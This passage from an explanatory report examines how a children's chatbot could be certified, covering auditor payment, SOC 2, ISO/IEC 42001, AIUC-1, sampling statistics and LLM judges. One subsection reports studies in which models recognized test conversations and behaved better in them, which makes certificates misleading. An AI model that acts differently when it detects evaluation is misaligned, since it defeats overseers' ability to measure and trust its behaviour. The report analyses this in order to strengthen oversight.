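A regulator or industry body following Gujarat's model would assign certifiers at random and pay them a fixed fee from a common pool. (California's 2026 laws also contain rules on auditor payment.) A second certifier would recheck a random portion of the work. It should judge the same transcripts again to catch lenient verdicts, and hold new conversations in case the first certifier asked only easy questions. Certifiers will agree less often than pollution readings do, because two honest people can disagree about whether a reply is suitable for a seven-year-old. The program would have to find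 out how often honest judges disagree before cutting anyone's fee for inaccuracy.

Finally, the certifier should keep its questions secret. The standard itself can be public, so that companies know what counts as a failure, but an operator that knows the exact questions can train the model or write a filter to handle them without improving the product's answers to similar ones. Secrecy is harder to maintain than in a refrigerator test, because the operator's logs record every question to a hosted chatbot. An operator that works out which accounts belong to the certifier can read the whole test. The certifier therefore needs new questions for each round. It can publish the old ones so that outsiders can judge the test's quality.

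### When the model itself recognizes the test

Hidden accounts conceal the tester from the operator, but the model still receives the full text of the test. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that leading models can distinguish test conversations from real use well above chance, though with many errors. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. In some experiments, models also behaved better in situations they judged to be tests.

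Volkswagen deliberately programmed its cars to detect emissions tests, but a model can learn the typical features of tests from its training data without anyone planning it. A certificate could therefore be misleading even if the operator and the certifier are both honest.

The effect on a measured failure rate is easy to calculate. Let *r* be the share of test conversations that the model recognizes, *f*ₜ its failure rate in those, and *f* its failure rate in real use. If the model behaves normally in the tests it doesn't recognize, the certifier measures

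r × fₜ + (1 − r) × f

Suppose the chatbot fails in 10 of every 10,000 real conversations, but in only 1 of every 10,000 that it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 80% of tests, the certifier would measure about 2.8 failures per 10,000 conversations. A larger sample would make the certifier more confident in that figure without bringing it closer to the real rate.

It is unclear how serious this is for a children's chatbot. Much of the research used elaborate scenarios in which a model had a chance to misbehave, and these may contain more clues than a child's short question about matches. But test questions written by adults tend to be better spelled than real children's questions and to reach a dangerous subject sooner.

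The certifier can measure part of the problem by mixing its test conversations with real ones and using a model to sort them. If the model does much better than chance, the tests are too artificial. If it does no better, that is reassuring but not conclusive, because the chatbot's own model may detect clues that the sorting model missed, and its reasoning may not mention them. The closest equivalent of a road test is to judge a random sample of real conversations, with the children's personal details removed. This leaves no test for the chatbot's model to detect, but the certifier has to make sure that the operator hands over complete logs.

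## SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1: certifying a company's controls

For most of the certificates that AI companies advertise today, an auditor examines the company's controls, meaning the procedures and technical safeguards it uses to prevent and handle problems. Few involve hidden test accounts or random samples of real conversations. Of the three best-known schemes, SOC 2 mainly covers data security, ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, and AIUC-1 adds tests of the AI product itself. All three are aimed at business customers, but the operator of a children's chatbot would encounter them when choosing a model supplier and might want one for its own product.

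### SOC 2: controls on a date or over a period

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) governs SOC 2, and only an independent firm of certified public accountants may issue a SOC 2 report. The auditor compares a company's controls with the institute's criteria for security and, if the company wants, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company receives the auditor's opinion and a description of the system, not a certificate, although companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified".

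In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Suppose the chatbot's operator promises to cancel a departing employee's access to children's conversations within a day. For Type I, the auditor checks that the procedure would achieve this if staff followed it. For Type II, the auditor might pick 25 of the year's departures and look up when each person's access ended. If staff missed the deadline for 10% of departures, a random sample of 25 would contain no late case about 7% of the time. Each case is much easier to judge than a chatbot's reply, because the auditor only has to compare two dates.

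A Type II report lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions, so a careful buyer can learn a lot from it. But companies usually share the report only under a confidentiality agreement, so a parent would see only the badge.

SOC 2 assessments also cover a narrow subject. Carahsoft's *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude* (2026), a document for a Texas cloud security program, describes Anthropic's Claude models as running in a "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment" that keeps each organization's data separate. An operator that uses Claude for its chatbot would have some assurance about where children's messages go, but none about how Claude answers them.

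### ISO/IEC 42001: a standard for managing AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems. To meet it, a company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself, and correct what goes wrong. CEPA, a policy institute, calls the standard "AI's first global trust mark" and reports that AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold certificates.

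The standard sets no limit on harmful outputs because each company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. One chatbot operator might accept a harmful reply in one conversation per thousand and another in one per million. Both could be certified if they justified their criteria and followed their procedures.

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the certifiers. According to iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, it adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, covering auditors' competence, audit length, and when to suspend a certificate. Accreditation bodies use it to assess certifiers. India's NABCB, for example, goes through it clause by clause in its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026). Certifiers can also work without accreditation. Linford & Company's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services*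 states that the audit firm's ISO 42001 certificates are not yet accredited, which a buyer could easily miss on a list of badges.

Under UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026), a certificate typically lasts three years, with surveillance audits at least once a year, and the certifier may also inspect without warning. The client must report any change that could affect its conformity, including changes to models, data and important suppliers, before deploying it. If it fails to do so, the certificate is no longer valid. But a chatbot operator can't report a new model that its supplier introduced without notice, so it would need a right to advance notice in its contract with the supplier.

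The same terms rule out any "certification of a separate product, system output, or application". They also forbid clients from implying in advertising that the certifier endorses or guarantees an AI system, and cap the certifier's liability at the fees and expenses the client paid. So a certifier that approves a careless company risks little money, though it does risk its reputation and accreditation.

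### One scope statement, word by word

Salesforce, which sells customer relationship software, lists its certificate publicly in *ISO 42001:2023*, under the heading "ISO 42001:2023 - Salesforce AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI".

- **"ISO 42001:2023"** identifies the standard and its edition. It tells an informed reader that the auditor examined a management system.
- **"Salesforce AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI"** limits which parts of the business the auditor looked at. Agentforce is a product for building AI agents, and Slack AI is a set of features in a workplace messaging app. A buyer shouldn't assume that the certificate covers any product missing from the list.

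The heading doesn't identify a model, software version or test result. It also can't cover what customers do with the products. A shop that builds a support agent on Agentforce writes the agent's instructions and connects it to the shop's own data, and Salesforce's auditor has not examined either.

The exact wording of such statements matters. Anthropic (2025) announced "accredited certification" for "our AI management system". The first phrase means that an accreditation body had assessed the certifier, and the second means that the certificate covers Anthropic's procedures, not Claude. On a help page, Anthropic lists the certificate for its commercial products and refers users of its consumer plans to a different page. Other holders word their claims less carefully. Anaplan, which makes planning software, writes that the standard certifies a system that "actually proves" a company's commitments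 to transparency and accountability. "Proves" is too strong, though an auditor who finds the procedures in place does have good evidence of effort.

### AIUC-1: testing the agent as well

AIUC-1 comes closer to certifying behavior. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote it for AI agents, systems that take actions such as issuing refunds or sending messages. Fortune (2025) reports that the start-up launched with $15 million from investors. In July 2026, AIUC sent the full list of AIUC-1 requirements to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, with its *Response to Consultation*.

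According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC first helps an applicant fix gaps in its controls, then tests the applicant's agent, and an outside audit follows. Sensiba, one of the audit firms, says that auditors must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. AIUC then reviews the material and issues a certificate that lasts twelve months. During that time, outside experts must test the agent at least every three months for harmful replies, invented facts and unauthorized actions, among other things.

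Several requirements would be useful for a children's chatbot, though they leave important decisions open.

| Requirement | What the company must do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk taxonomy | Define categories of risk, with levels of severity | Which replies count as harmful to a seven-year-old |
| Out-of-scope outputs | Block them, and have outsiders test the agent every quarter | Whether politics, for example, is out of scope |
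| Harmful outputs | Block them, and have outsiders test the agent every quarter | How many test conversations, and how many failures are acceptable |
| Human review (optional) | Flag high-risk replies for a person to check | Whether the company does this at all |
| Failure plan | Name who responds when a reply causes significant harm, and plan the remedy | How quickly the company must act |

The biggest gap is that neither the requirements nor the guidance on testing sets a pass mark. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a summary of a podcast with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, reports the claim that an agent either passes thousands of simulated attacks or doesn't. But an agent that resists 99% of 5,000 attacks still fails 50 times, and it is unclear whether that counts as a pass. A company should formally approve changes with a material effect, such as those that shift its own evaluation results by 10%,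 which is one of the few numbers in the text.

AIUC has also published no procedure or grace period for a failed quarterly test, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. His *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* also warns that the vendor chooses which agent to submit and that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety requirements.

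Certified companies include the AI voice company ElevenLabs, the automation company UiPath, and Intercom, for its customer-service agent Fin, according to AI Era's *AIUC-1*. ElevenLabs also gave technical advice on the standard. This is common in standard-setting, but it gives a certified company some influence over the requirements it has to meet.

AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety, and that testing the underlying model alone can't establish whether a particular product is properly controlled.

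### Does an insurer have better incentives?

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. ElevenLabs bought the first policy in February 2026. The policy covers financial losses from data leaks and from false statements by ElevenLabs' agents, and traditional insurers back it, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies took fees from the companies they rated and many ratings were too generous. AIUC's founders answer that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly.

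Their argument is strong when applied to an insurer that pays claims from its own money. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), uses it to argue for mandatory liability insurance in place of certifiers that developers choose and pay. An insurer also has a strong reason to test its customers, because companies that expect trouble are the most eager to buy insurance.

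But AIUC doesn't carry most of the risk, according to Mindgard, which reports that it is an intermediary for a licensed insurer. The insurer pays the claims, while AIUC earns a commission and possibly a bonus when claims are low. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company pays $100,000 for $5 million of cover, and lax testing passes an agent whose yearly chance of a full payout is 3% instead of 1%. The insurer's expected payout rises from $50,000 to $150,000, so it can expect to lose money on the policy. An intermediary with a 15% commission still earns $15,000 and loses at most its bonus on that policy. The insurer would eventually notice and could end the partnership, a serious threat to AIUC, but it may need years of claims to tell bad testing from bad luck.

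Insurance is also optional. When a certified company doesn't buy it, AIUC faces no insurance claims from that company and is in much the same position as any other certifier that is paid a fee.

An insurer cares about the losses its policy covers. A business can make a claim if it loses money because an agent invented a refund policy, but a child who becomes too attached to a chatbot probably won't make one, and her parents may never connect the harm to the product. The insurer could also exclude a known danger from coverage, which protects the insurer without making the chatbot safer.

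An insurer that has to cover the losses should judge costly, visible failures more strictly than a certifier that only collects fees. AIUC has part of that incentive. For harm to children, Gujarat's approach of paying auditors for accuracy looks more promising because it doesn't require waiting for a lawsuit.

### The allegations against Delve

Any scheme that relies on documents is vulnerable to auditors who don't check them. In March 2026 an anonymous author, DeepDelver, alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the start-up of that name, which sells software for preparing SOC 2 and similar audits, produced fake evidence and wrote conclusions for audit firms that then approved them without real checks. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports a further allegation that some conclusions existed before the observation period had ended. A Type II report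 written that way would be worthless, because the auditor can't know whether a control will work for the rest of the period.

Delve denies the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that the company does not conduct audits or issue reports, and that its software only helps customers meet the requirements. According to IANS Research, Delve also says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that what critics call pre-filled evidence consists of standard templates.

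The template explanation is plausible for some of the evidence. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* relays a claim that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typing error. Honest reports can share much standard wording, so this alone proves little. But templates would not explain the alleged conclusions that predate the tests. If that allegation is true, the auditors who signed the reports are at fault, whatever Delve did. The start-up investor Y Combinator has since parted ways with Delve, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, but that doesn't establish whether the allegations are true. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the accounting commentator Blake Oliver found them specific enough to take seriously but had not verified them himself.

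Low prices may have contributed, as with Gujarat's underpaid audits. ComplianceHub reports that Delve's price fell from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certification and a security test included. A buyer who receives only the finished report can't easily tell a cheap but honest audit from an invented one. A second auditor could tell them apart by asking for the dated records behind a few of the tests.

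### Do process certificates predict outcomes?

The best evidence comes from older management standards. In a 2010 study, David Levine and Michael Toffel compared California companies that adopted ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, with similar companies that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive and grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in 2005 that US factories certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, reduced their pollution more than other factories. Companies in both studies chose whether to seek certification, so those that did may already have been better managed.

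These results suggest that a process certificate can carry some information about outcomes, even when the standard sets no limits on them. But an environmental manager can measure a chimney's emissions and see whether a change has reduced them. A chatbot company that doesn't measure its failure rate lacks that feedback, and its procedures could be well organized without making its replies any safer.

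ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 are probably too new for similar studies. Practitioners are skeptical of hurried certification in general. In one survey, 87% of cybersecurity managers said quick compliance programs were increasing risk (Fadilpašić, 2026). The survey measures opinion, though, and the managers may have been thinking of particular bad experiences.

Researchers could test whether AI certificates predict anything by asking certified and uncertified chatbots the same questions through ordinary accounts, much as Edelman compared websites with and without TRUSTe's seal. They would need to compare products of similar complexity and repeat the test after some of the uncertified companies had obtained certificates.

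### Auditing how a company responds to failure

The best defense of process certificates is that an auditor can list what a company did each time it learned of a bad reply, whereas nobody can list everything a chatbot might say. Suppose a parent complains that the chatbot told her son to jump from a window. The auditor can trace when the complaint arrived, who read it, how the company changed the prompt or filter, whether staff tested similar questions afterward, and whether the same failure came back. An auditor who traced twenty such cases would learn a good deal about the operator. Those findings would remain relevant after the company changed models, even if the results of earlier behavior tests might not.

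The auditor could also pose as a parent, send in a complaint about a real bad reply and time the response, so it needn't rely on the company's own files. FoloToy's bear Kumma improved between PIRG's two rounds of tests, which shows how much a company's response can matter.

This kind of audit works only for failures that somebody notices. Parents miss much of what a chatbot says, and a child may enjoy a conversation that would alarm an adult. An operator could have a perfect record of handling complaints because it receives few. The auditor should also check how the operator looks for bad replies that nobody reports, and how many conversations its staff read.

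## What a sample of conversations can prove

An auditor can find out how a company handles the bad replies it knows about, but a parent also wants to know how often the chatbot gives bad replies. A certifier has to judge a sample of conversations to estimate that. Suppose it draws 3,000 at random from the million that children hold with the example chatbot in a day, and finds no failures. The chatbot may still fail sometimes, because the certifier has seen only 0.3% of one day's conversations, but it can calculate how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

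### Three thousand clean conversations

If the chatbot fails in a share p of conversations, and the conversations are independent of one another, the chance of drawing n clean ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 0.2%, a certifier would draw 3,000 clean conversations only about once in 400 attempts, so it can rule out that rate with some confidence. At 0.01% it would do so 74% of the time. The upper confidence bound is the rate at which this chance falls to a chosen level, usually 5%:

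(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 3,000 the bound is 0.1%. A perfect result is therefore compatible with 1,000 bad conversations a day.

The 95% confidence describes the method. If the true failure rate were above 0.1%, at least 95% of such samples would contain a failure. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance this chatbot's failure rate is below 0.1%. That chance would also depend on how many bad chatbots apply for the certificate.

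| Limit on the failure rate | Bad conversations a day at that limit | Clean conversations needed | Needed under Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 million |
| 0.01% | 100 | 30,000 | 150 million |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 10 | 300,000 | 15 billion |

Hoeffding's inequality, in the last column, limits how far a sample's average is likely to be from the true average. Dobriban lists it among the standard tools for evaluating generative models. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no more than t above the measured one, a certifier needs ln(20) / (2t²) conversations. This number is so large because the inequality holds for any scores between 0 and 1, including scores that vary far more than a long run of zeros. For yes-or-no verdicts, the exact formula is equally valid and needs 500 times fewer conversations at the 0.1% limit.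 The textbook margin of error, which assumes a normal distribution, errs in the opposite direction, since after zero failures it is zero whatever the sample size.

A rule that allows no failures can reject good products. A chatbot that fails once in 10,000 conversations would fail a 3,000-conversation test about 26% of the time. With 10,000 conversations, the certifier could allow up to four failures and still support the 0.1% limit, and the same chatbot would pass more than 99% of the time. As with Energy Star's retests, the certifier has to set the allowance before testing.

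An operator could also try several versions of its chatbot and submit whichever passes. If it tries 20, each with a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass a 3,000-conversation test. The simplest correction divides the 5% risk of error among the 20 attempts, which raises the requirement to about 6,000 conversations without a failure for each version.

### A judge that misses failures

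At three minutes per conversation, a person would need 150 hours to judge 3,000 conversations and more than seven working years to judge 300,000. A certifier will therefore be tempted to use a language model as the judge, but language models misjudge some conversations.

Suppose the judge catches 80% of failures. The sample puts an upper limit of 0.1% on the rate of detected failures, so the limit for all failures is 0.1% / 0.8 = 0.125%, or 1,250 bad conversations a day. The certifier also has to estimate that 80%. If people label 100 failed conversations and the judge catches 80 of them, its true catch rate could be as low as 72%, which raises the limit to about 0.14%. Each of these two estimates has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence could be as low as 90%.

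False alarms distort the result in the other direction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests. Applied to failures, it is:

failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

If a judge catches 80% of failures, wrongly flags 1% of good conversations and flags 1.08% of all conversations, the corrected failure rate is (1.08 − 1) / (80 − 1), or 0.1%. But in a sample of 3,000, chance typically moves the flagged share by about 0.19 percentage points, more than twice the 0.08-point difference the certifier is trying to measure. In an example from Lee and colleagues with a weaker judge, it takes about 200 human-labeled cases just to narrow the uncertainty to ten percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*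 (2026) also warns that corrected estimates can become unstable when the labeled set is small.

For failures this rare, it is easier to have people read every conversation the judge flags, which is about 32 in the example. False alarms then only take up reviewers' time, but the certifier still has to allow for failures the judge missed.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) puts the burden of proof on the product, as a safety certificate should. The certifier assumes that the failure rate is above the limit and certifies the product only if the evidence against that assumption is strong enough. To test it, the judge labels a large sample, and the certifier compares the resulting failure rate with a threshold adjusted for the judge's errors.

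Judges differ in which mistakes they make. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that process speech, compared a judge with human reviewers on 500 responses. The judge caught 183 of the 186 unsafe responses but also flagged 43 safe ones, often because the topic sounded dangerous. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested another judge, which passed unsafe responses more often than it flagged safe ones. It agreed with people on 93% of 200 responses, but the reported totals imply that people found 13 of the 100 it passed to be unsafe and one of the 100 it flagged to be safe. This second judge would be dangerous for a certifier to rely on, although its overall agreement was slightly higher than the first one's 90.8%. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared automated judges on 35,508 responses in Chinese and found that none was best on every measure.

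The accuracy of AI judges also depends on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that models were fairly reliable at spotting overt harm such as violence, but unreliable at judging advice in regulated fields such as finance. Different models often disagreed about the same output. A children's chatbot that gives plausible but wrong medical advice, or slowly encourages a child to confide only in it, may therefore be harder to judge than one that swears.

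The certifier also needs enough known failures to measure the catch rate. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it would have to read about 100,000 random conversations to find 100 failures, so it will probably provoke them instead. Lee and colleagues' correction can handle a labeled set with a larger share of failures than ordinary use, as long as the judge is equally good at catching provoked failures and those that occur in ordinary use. But provoked failures may be more blatant, in which case the measured catch rate will be too high.

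### Replies from the same conversation

A certifier can make its sample look larger by counting replies instead of conversations. If it judges 300 conversations with ten replies each, it has 3,000 replies, but the formula gives a bound of 0.1% per reply only if failures are independent. Replies in the same conversation are not independent, because once a chatbot has started to play along with a dangerous game, its next replies are more likely to be bad too.

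Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering reduces the useful size of a sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of replies per conversation, and ρ is the correlation between failures in the same conversation. With ten replies and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 3,000 replies count as only about 811 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.37%. If one bad reply always meant that all ten in the conversation were bad, the 3,000 replies would count as only 300.

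The certifier can't estimate ρ from a clean sample, because the sample contains no failures to correlate. The safest approach is to count each conversation once and treat it as a failure if any reply breaks the standard. The 300 clean conversations then support an upper bound of 1% on the share of conversations that fail, which is less impressive but doesn't depend on a guess about ρ.

The same problem arises when one child contributes thirty conversations to the sample, or when a tester asks 100 questions thirty times each. Dobriban mentions repeated generations from the same input as a source of clustered data. Repetition helps the certifier find occasional errors, but 3,000 answers to 100 questions still cover only 100 situations.

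### A separate sample for self-harm

Random samples contain few conversations about the subjects that worry parents most. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's million daily conversations concern self-harm, and the chatbot fails in 5% of those while handling everything else perfectly. Each day, 500 children would raise the subject and get a harmful response. The overall failure rate would be only 0.05%, and a sample of 3,000 would include about 30 conversations about self-harm. About 22% of the time, the sample would contain no failures and the chatbot would receive a clean certificate.

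A separate sample of 1,000 conversations about self-harm would contain about 50 failures, and the chance of finding none is negligible. Even a sample of 59 would include at least one failure 95% of the time. If none of the 1,000 contained a failure, the certifier could put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate for this subject, or about 30 children a day.

The certifier should publish this result separately, because self-harm makes up so little of the chatbot's use that averaging the result into the overall bound would barely change the bound. If the certifier does combine the groups, it has to weight each group's failure rate by its share of real conversations. Adding 1,000 self-harm conversations to the 3,000 random ones without weights would make self-harm 25 times as common in the sample as in real use.

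The relevant conversations are hard to find. The operator can search its logs with a classifier, but the classifier will miss a child who says only that she wants to "go to sleep and not come back". Experts can write test conversations that include such hints, but nobody knows how closely these match what children say. A certifier could use both methods, and check a random sample of the conversations the classifier did not flag to estimate how many it missed.

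### What happens outside the sampled population

These bounds, like those from more elaborate methods, apply only to the population the certifier sampled. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives an upper limit on a safety judge's own error, but the limit holds only if the certification sample and later use follow the same distribution. That distribution can include hostile prompts and long conversations, but the certifier has to include them in the sample to test for them.

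Determined users are a particular problem because, instead of picking messages at random, they try different phrasings until one works and then share it. If one conversation in 1,000 uses a trick that succeeds 90% of the time, the overall failure rate rises by 0.09 percentage points, nearly doubling a rate of 0.1%. The random sample would still be correct for the weeks before the trick spread. For these users, it would be more useful to know how long skilled testers took to break the filter than how often ordinary children break it by accident.

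A change in the users' ages can have the same effect. Suppose the chatbot fails in 0.05% of conversations with children aged 8 to 12 and in 1% of those with teenagers. If the certifier sampled only the younger group and teenagers later account for a fifth of conversations, the overall failure rate becomes 0.24%, nearly five times as high, even if the model, prompt and filter stay the same.

A careful certificate for the chatbot would therefore need wording along these lines:

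The certifier drew 3,000 English conversations at random from those that users aged 8 to 12 held with version 4.1 between March 1 and March 14. Trained reviewers found no failures under the published standard. With 95% confidence, no more than 1 in 1,000 such conversations contained a failure that the reviewers would have recognized. They also found none in a separate random sample of 1,000 conversations about self-harm, so the rate for that subject was at most 3 in 1,000, at the same confidence level. These results do not cover teenagers, other languages, or deliberate attempts to defeat the filter.

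Few parents would read this on a box, but a seal could link to it. If the reviewers judged real conversations, the sample also avoids the problem of models behaving differently when they detect a test.

### gRoMA and the one-in-a-billion threshold

Aircraft engineers work with failure rates much lower than 1 in 1,000. For a safety-critical function such as flight control, the limit is one failure in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying high-risk AI systems in a similar way. First, a public authority sets the acceptable failure rate and the range of input variations that the system must handle. Then the developer uses two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to show that the system meets the limit. Neither tool needs access to the model's internals.

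RoMA tests how a classifier, a system that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, copes with small random changes to a single input:

1. The tester takes an input that the system labels correctly, such as a photo of a pedestrian.
2. The tester makes many slightly altered copies, typically about 1,000.
3. The system labels each copy, and RoMA records the highest confidence score it gives to any wrong label.
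4. RoMA checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, it rescales them with a formula called the Box-Cox transformation and checks again. If they still don't fit, it reports that it has failed.
5. RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong label's score would cross a set threshold.

gRoMA repeats this for a sample of inputs from one category, such as pedestrians, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to estimate the error in that average.

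The fitted curve lets RoMA estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear among the altered copies. In one example in *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021), the wrong-label scores for a picture averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 was about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so RoMA estimated that about 4% of altered copies would cross it. A tester could check that figure by counting the copies that did. But a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a threshold about six standard deviations above the average. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores usually lies only a little above three, so a tester can't tell from those scores whether the curve still fits at six.

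Even in the range where a check is possible, Levy and Katz found normally distributed scores for fewer than 13% of 10,000 test images before rescaling. With rescaling, RoMA produced a result in 82% of runs in one experiment and 90% in another. The images without a result may be the ones on which the system behaves most erratically, so an average that leaves them out could be too favorable.

Hoeffding's inequality is a bigger obstacle. Levy and Perl point out that a developer can use it to calculate in advance the sample needed for a limit of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence. That sample is ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs. At a million inputs a second, the test would take around 73,000 years, not counting the altered copies of each input. The exact formula for yes-or-no results would need only about 4.6 billion independent trials if none failed, which is enormous but conceivable in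 a simulator.

The published tests of gRoMA are far less precise than this. In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) used 100 images per category and measured robustness scores between 99.52% and 99.91%, with an error margin of five percentage points, which is 50 million times the aviation limit. To reach high confidence even in this margin, they assumed that individual scores lay within five standard deviations of the average, and they estimated the standard deviation from the same data. Without that assumption, Hoeffding's inequality would allow a chance of up to 61% that the error is larger than five points.

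Levy and Perl also cite a comparison in which RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of exact results for small neural networks. This is good evidence that RoMA can measure failure rates of several percent, but an error of one point is ten million times as large as a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Their main example, an automatic braking system, contains no measurements but shows how a regulator would divide the permitted risk among glare, lens damage and sensor noise, weighted by how often each occurs. A chatbot certifier could use the same method to set separate limits for self-harm, medical questions and ordinary conversation.

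gRoMA is also a poor fit for open conversation, because a chatbot's reply has no fixed list of wrong labels with confidence scores. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, applied RoMA to language models, but only as classifiers that decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. They replaced words with similar ones to produce up to 1,000 versions of each sentence. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random typing errors often break the assumption of normality for language models, and that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. Their strongest idea is the first stage, in which an authority publicly sets the acceptable failure rate before anyone runs a test. They write that no major jurisdiction has yet done this for high-risk AI. China does have official pass marks for generated content, but they are far looser than 10⁻⁹.

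### C-SafeGen's risk bound

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) presents a certificate designed for text generation. A guardrail model, which estimates how likely a text is to be unsafe, checks each reply as the language model writes it, roughly one sentence at a time. If a sentence looks unsafe, the system goes back and generates another. If it gets stuck, it adds random disturbances to the language model's internal state to push it toward a different reply.

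To certify a particular setup, the developer runs it on a calibration set, a sample of prompts that represents later use. The guardrail gives each reply a risk score between 0 and 1. C-SafeGen calculates an upper bound from the average score and the number of prompts N, using two formulas and keeping the lower result. One of these is a sharper version of Hoeffding's inequality, which takes into account that scores near zero vary little. When every score is zero and the confidence level is 95%, it becomes

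1 − 0.05^(1/N)

This is the same formula as for the clean conversations above, so C-SafeGen needs fewer samples than the basic inequality would require. It can also use graded scores as well as yes-or-no verdicts. With 500 prompts and an average score of 5%, the bound would be between 7% and 8%.

Kang and colleagues tested C-SafeGen on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two collections of harmful requests. They used two sizes of the open Llama model and added strings of text optimized to defeat the models' safeguards. C-SafeGen had the lowest average risk scores and the lowest bounds of the six approaches they compared. Every setup they certified for a risk limit of 0.10 stayed below that limit. C-SafeGen took about seven seconds per reply, or under five with caching, compared with more than 40 for generating ten replies and choosing the safest.

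A limit of 0.10 is weak evidence for a children's product, since 29 prompts that all scored zero would be enough to support it. But prompts designed to break a model are much harder than ordinary ones, so the result doesn't mean that a tenth of children's conversations would go wrong. Kang and colleagues don't report how many prompts the calibration set contained, so readers can't recalculate the bounds.

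A more serious problem is that the same guardrail model steers the replies and then scores them. Suppose a language model would give 100 harmful replies to 1,000 prompts, and the guardrail recognizes 90 of them. C-SafeGen replaces those 90. The other ten remain, with risk scores near zero because the guardrail rates them as safe. The certificate would then put the risk at no more than about 0.3%, while the true rate was 1%. Using the same guardrail for both tasks also gives C-SafeGen an advantage in the comparison, because it directly lowers the score used to compare the methods. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the guardrail's quality. A certifier could fix much of this by having people, or at least an unrelated model, judge the final replies.

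The proof of the main theorem bounds only the average risk, but the theorem's notation makes it easy to misread as a bound on each reply's risk. A chatbot with an average risk of 1% could still give some children replies that are certain to harm them.

### Are such guarantees better than benchmark scores?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, usually scored by the share a model answers correctly. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) complain that AI design relies on costly trial and error with benchmarks, while engineers who build aircraft and power grids can offer guarantees about how those systems behave. Levy and Perl make a similar case for their certificate, which states a limit and a range of conditions in advance so that anyone can repeat the test and challenge the result.

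Benchmark scores can also depend on trivial details. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) took 160 dangerous requests from a safety benchmark and wrote each in 20 versions, changing the formatting or the surrounding instructions but not the request itself. They tested 11 open models on every version and had another model judge the 35,200 responses. For most models, the safety score varied by at least five percentage points across versions, and for one it varied by 20. The models are much weaker than today's best, whose scores may vary less. But a developer that publishes a score for only one version could still have picked one that gave a favorable result.

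Stanovsky and colleagues also reject the comparison between benchmarks and crash tests. Engineers understand the physics of crashes well enough to infer that a car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h should also protect them at 60. Nobody has a comparable theory for language models, so a correct answer to one question guarantees little about the next.

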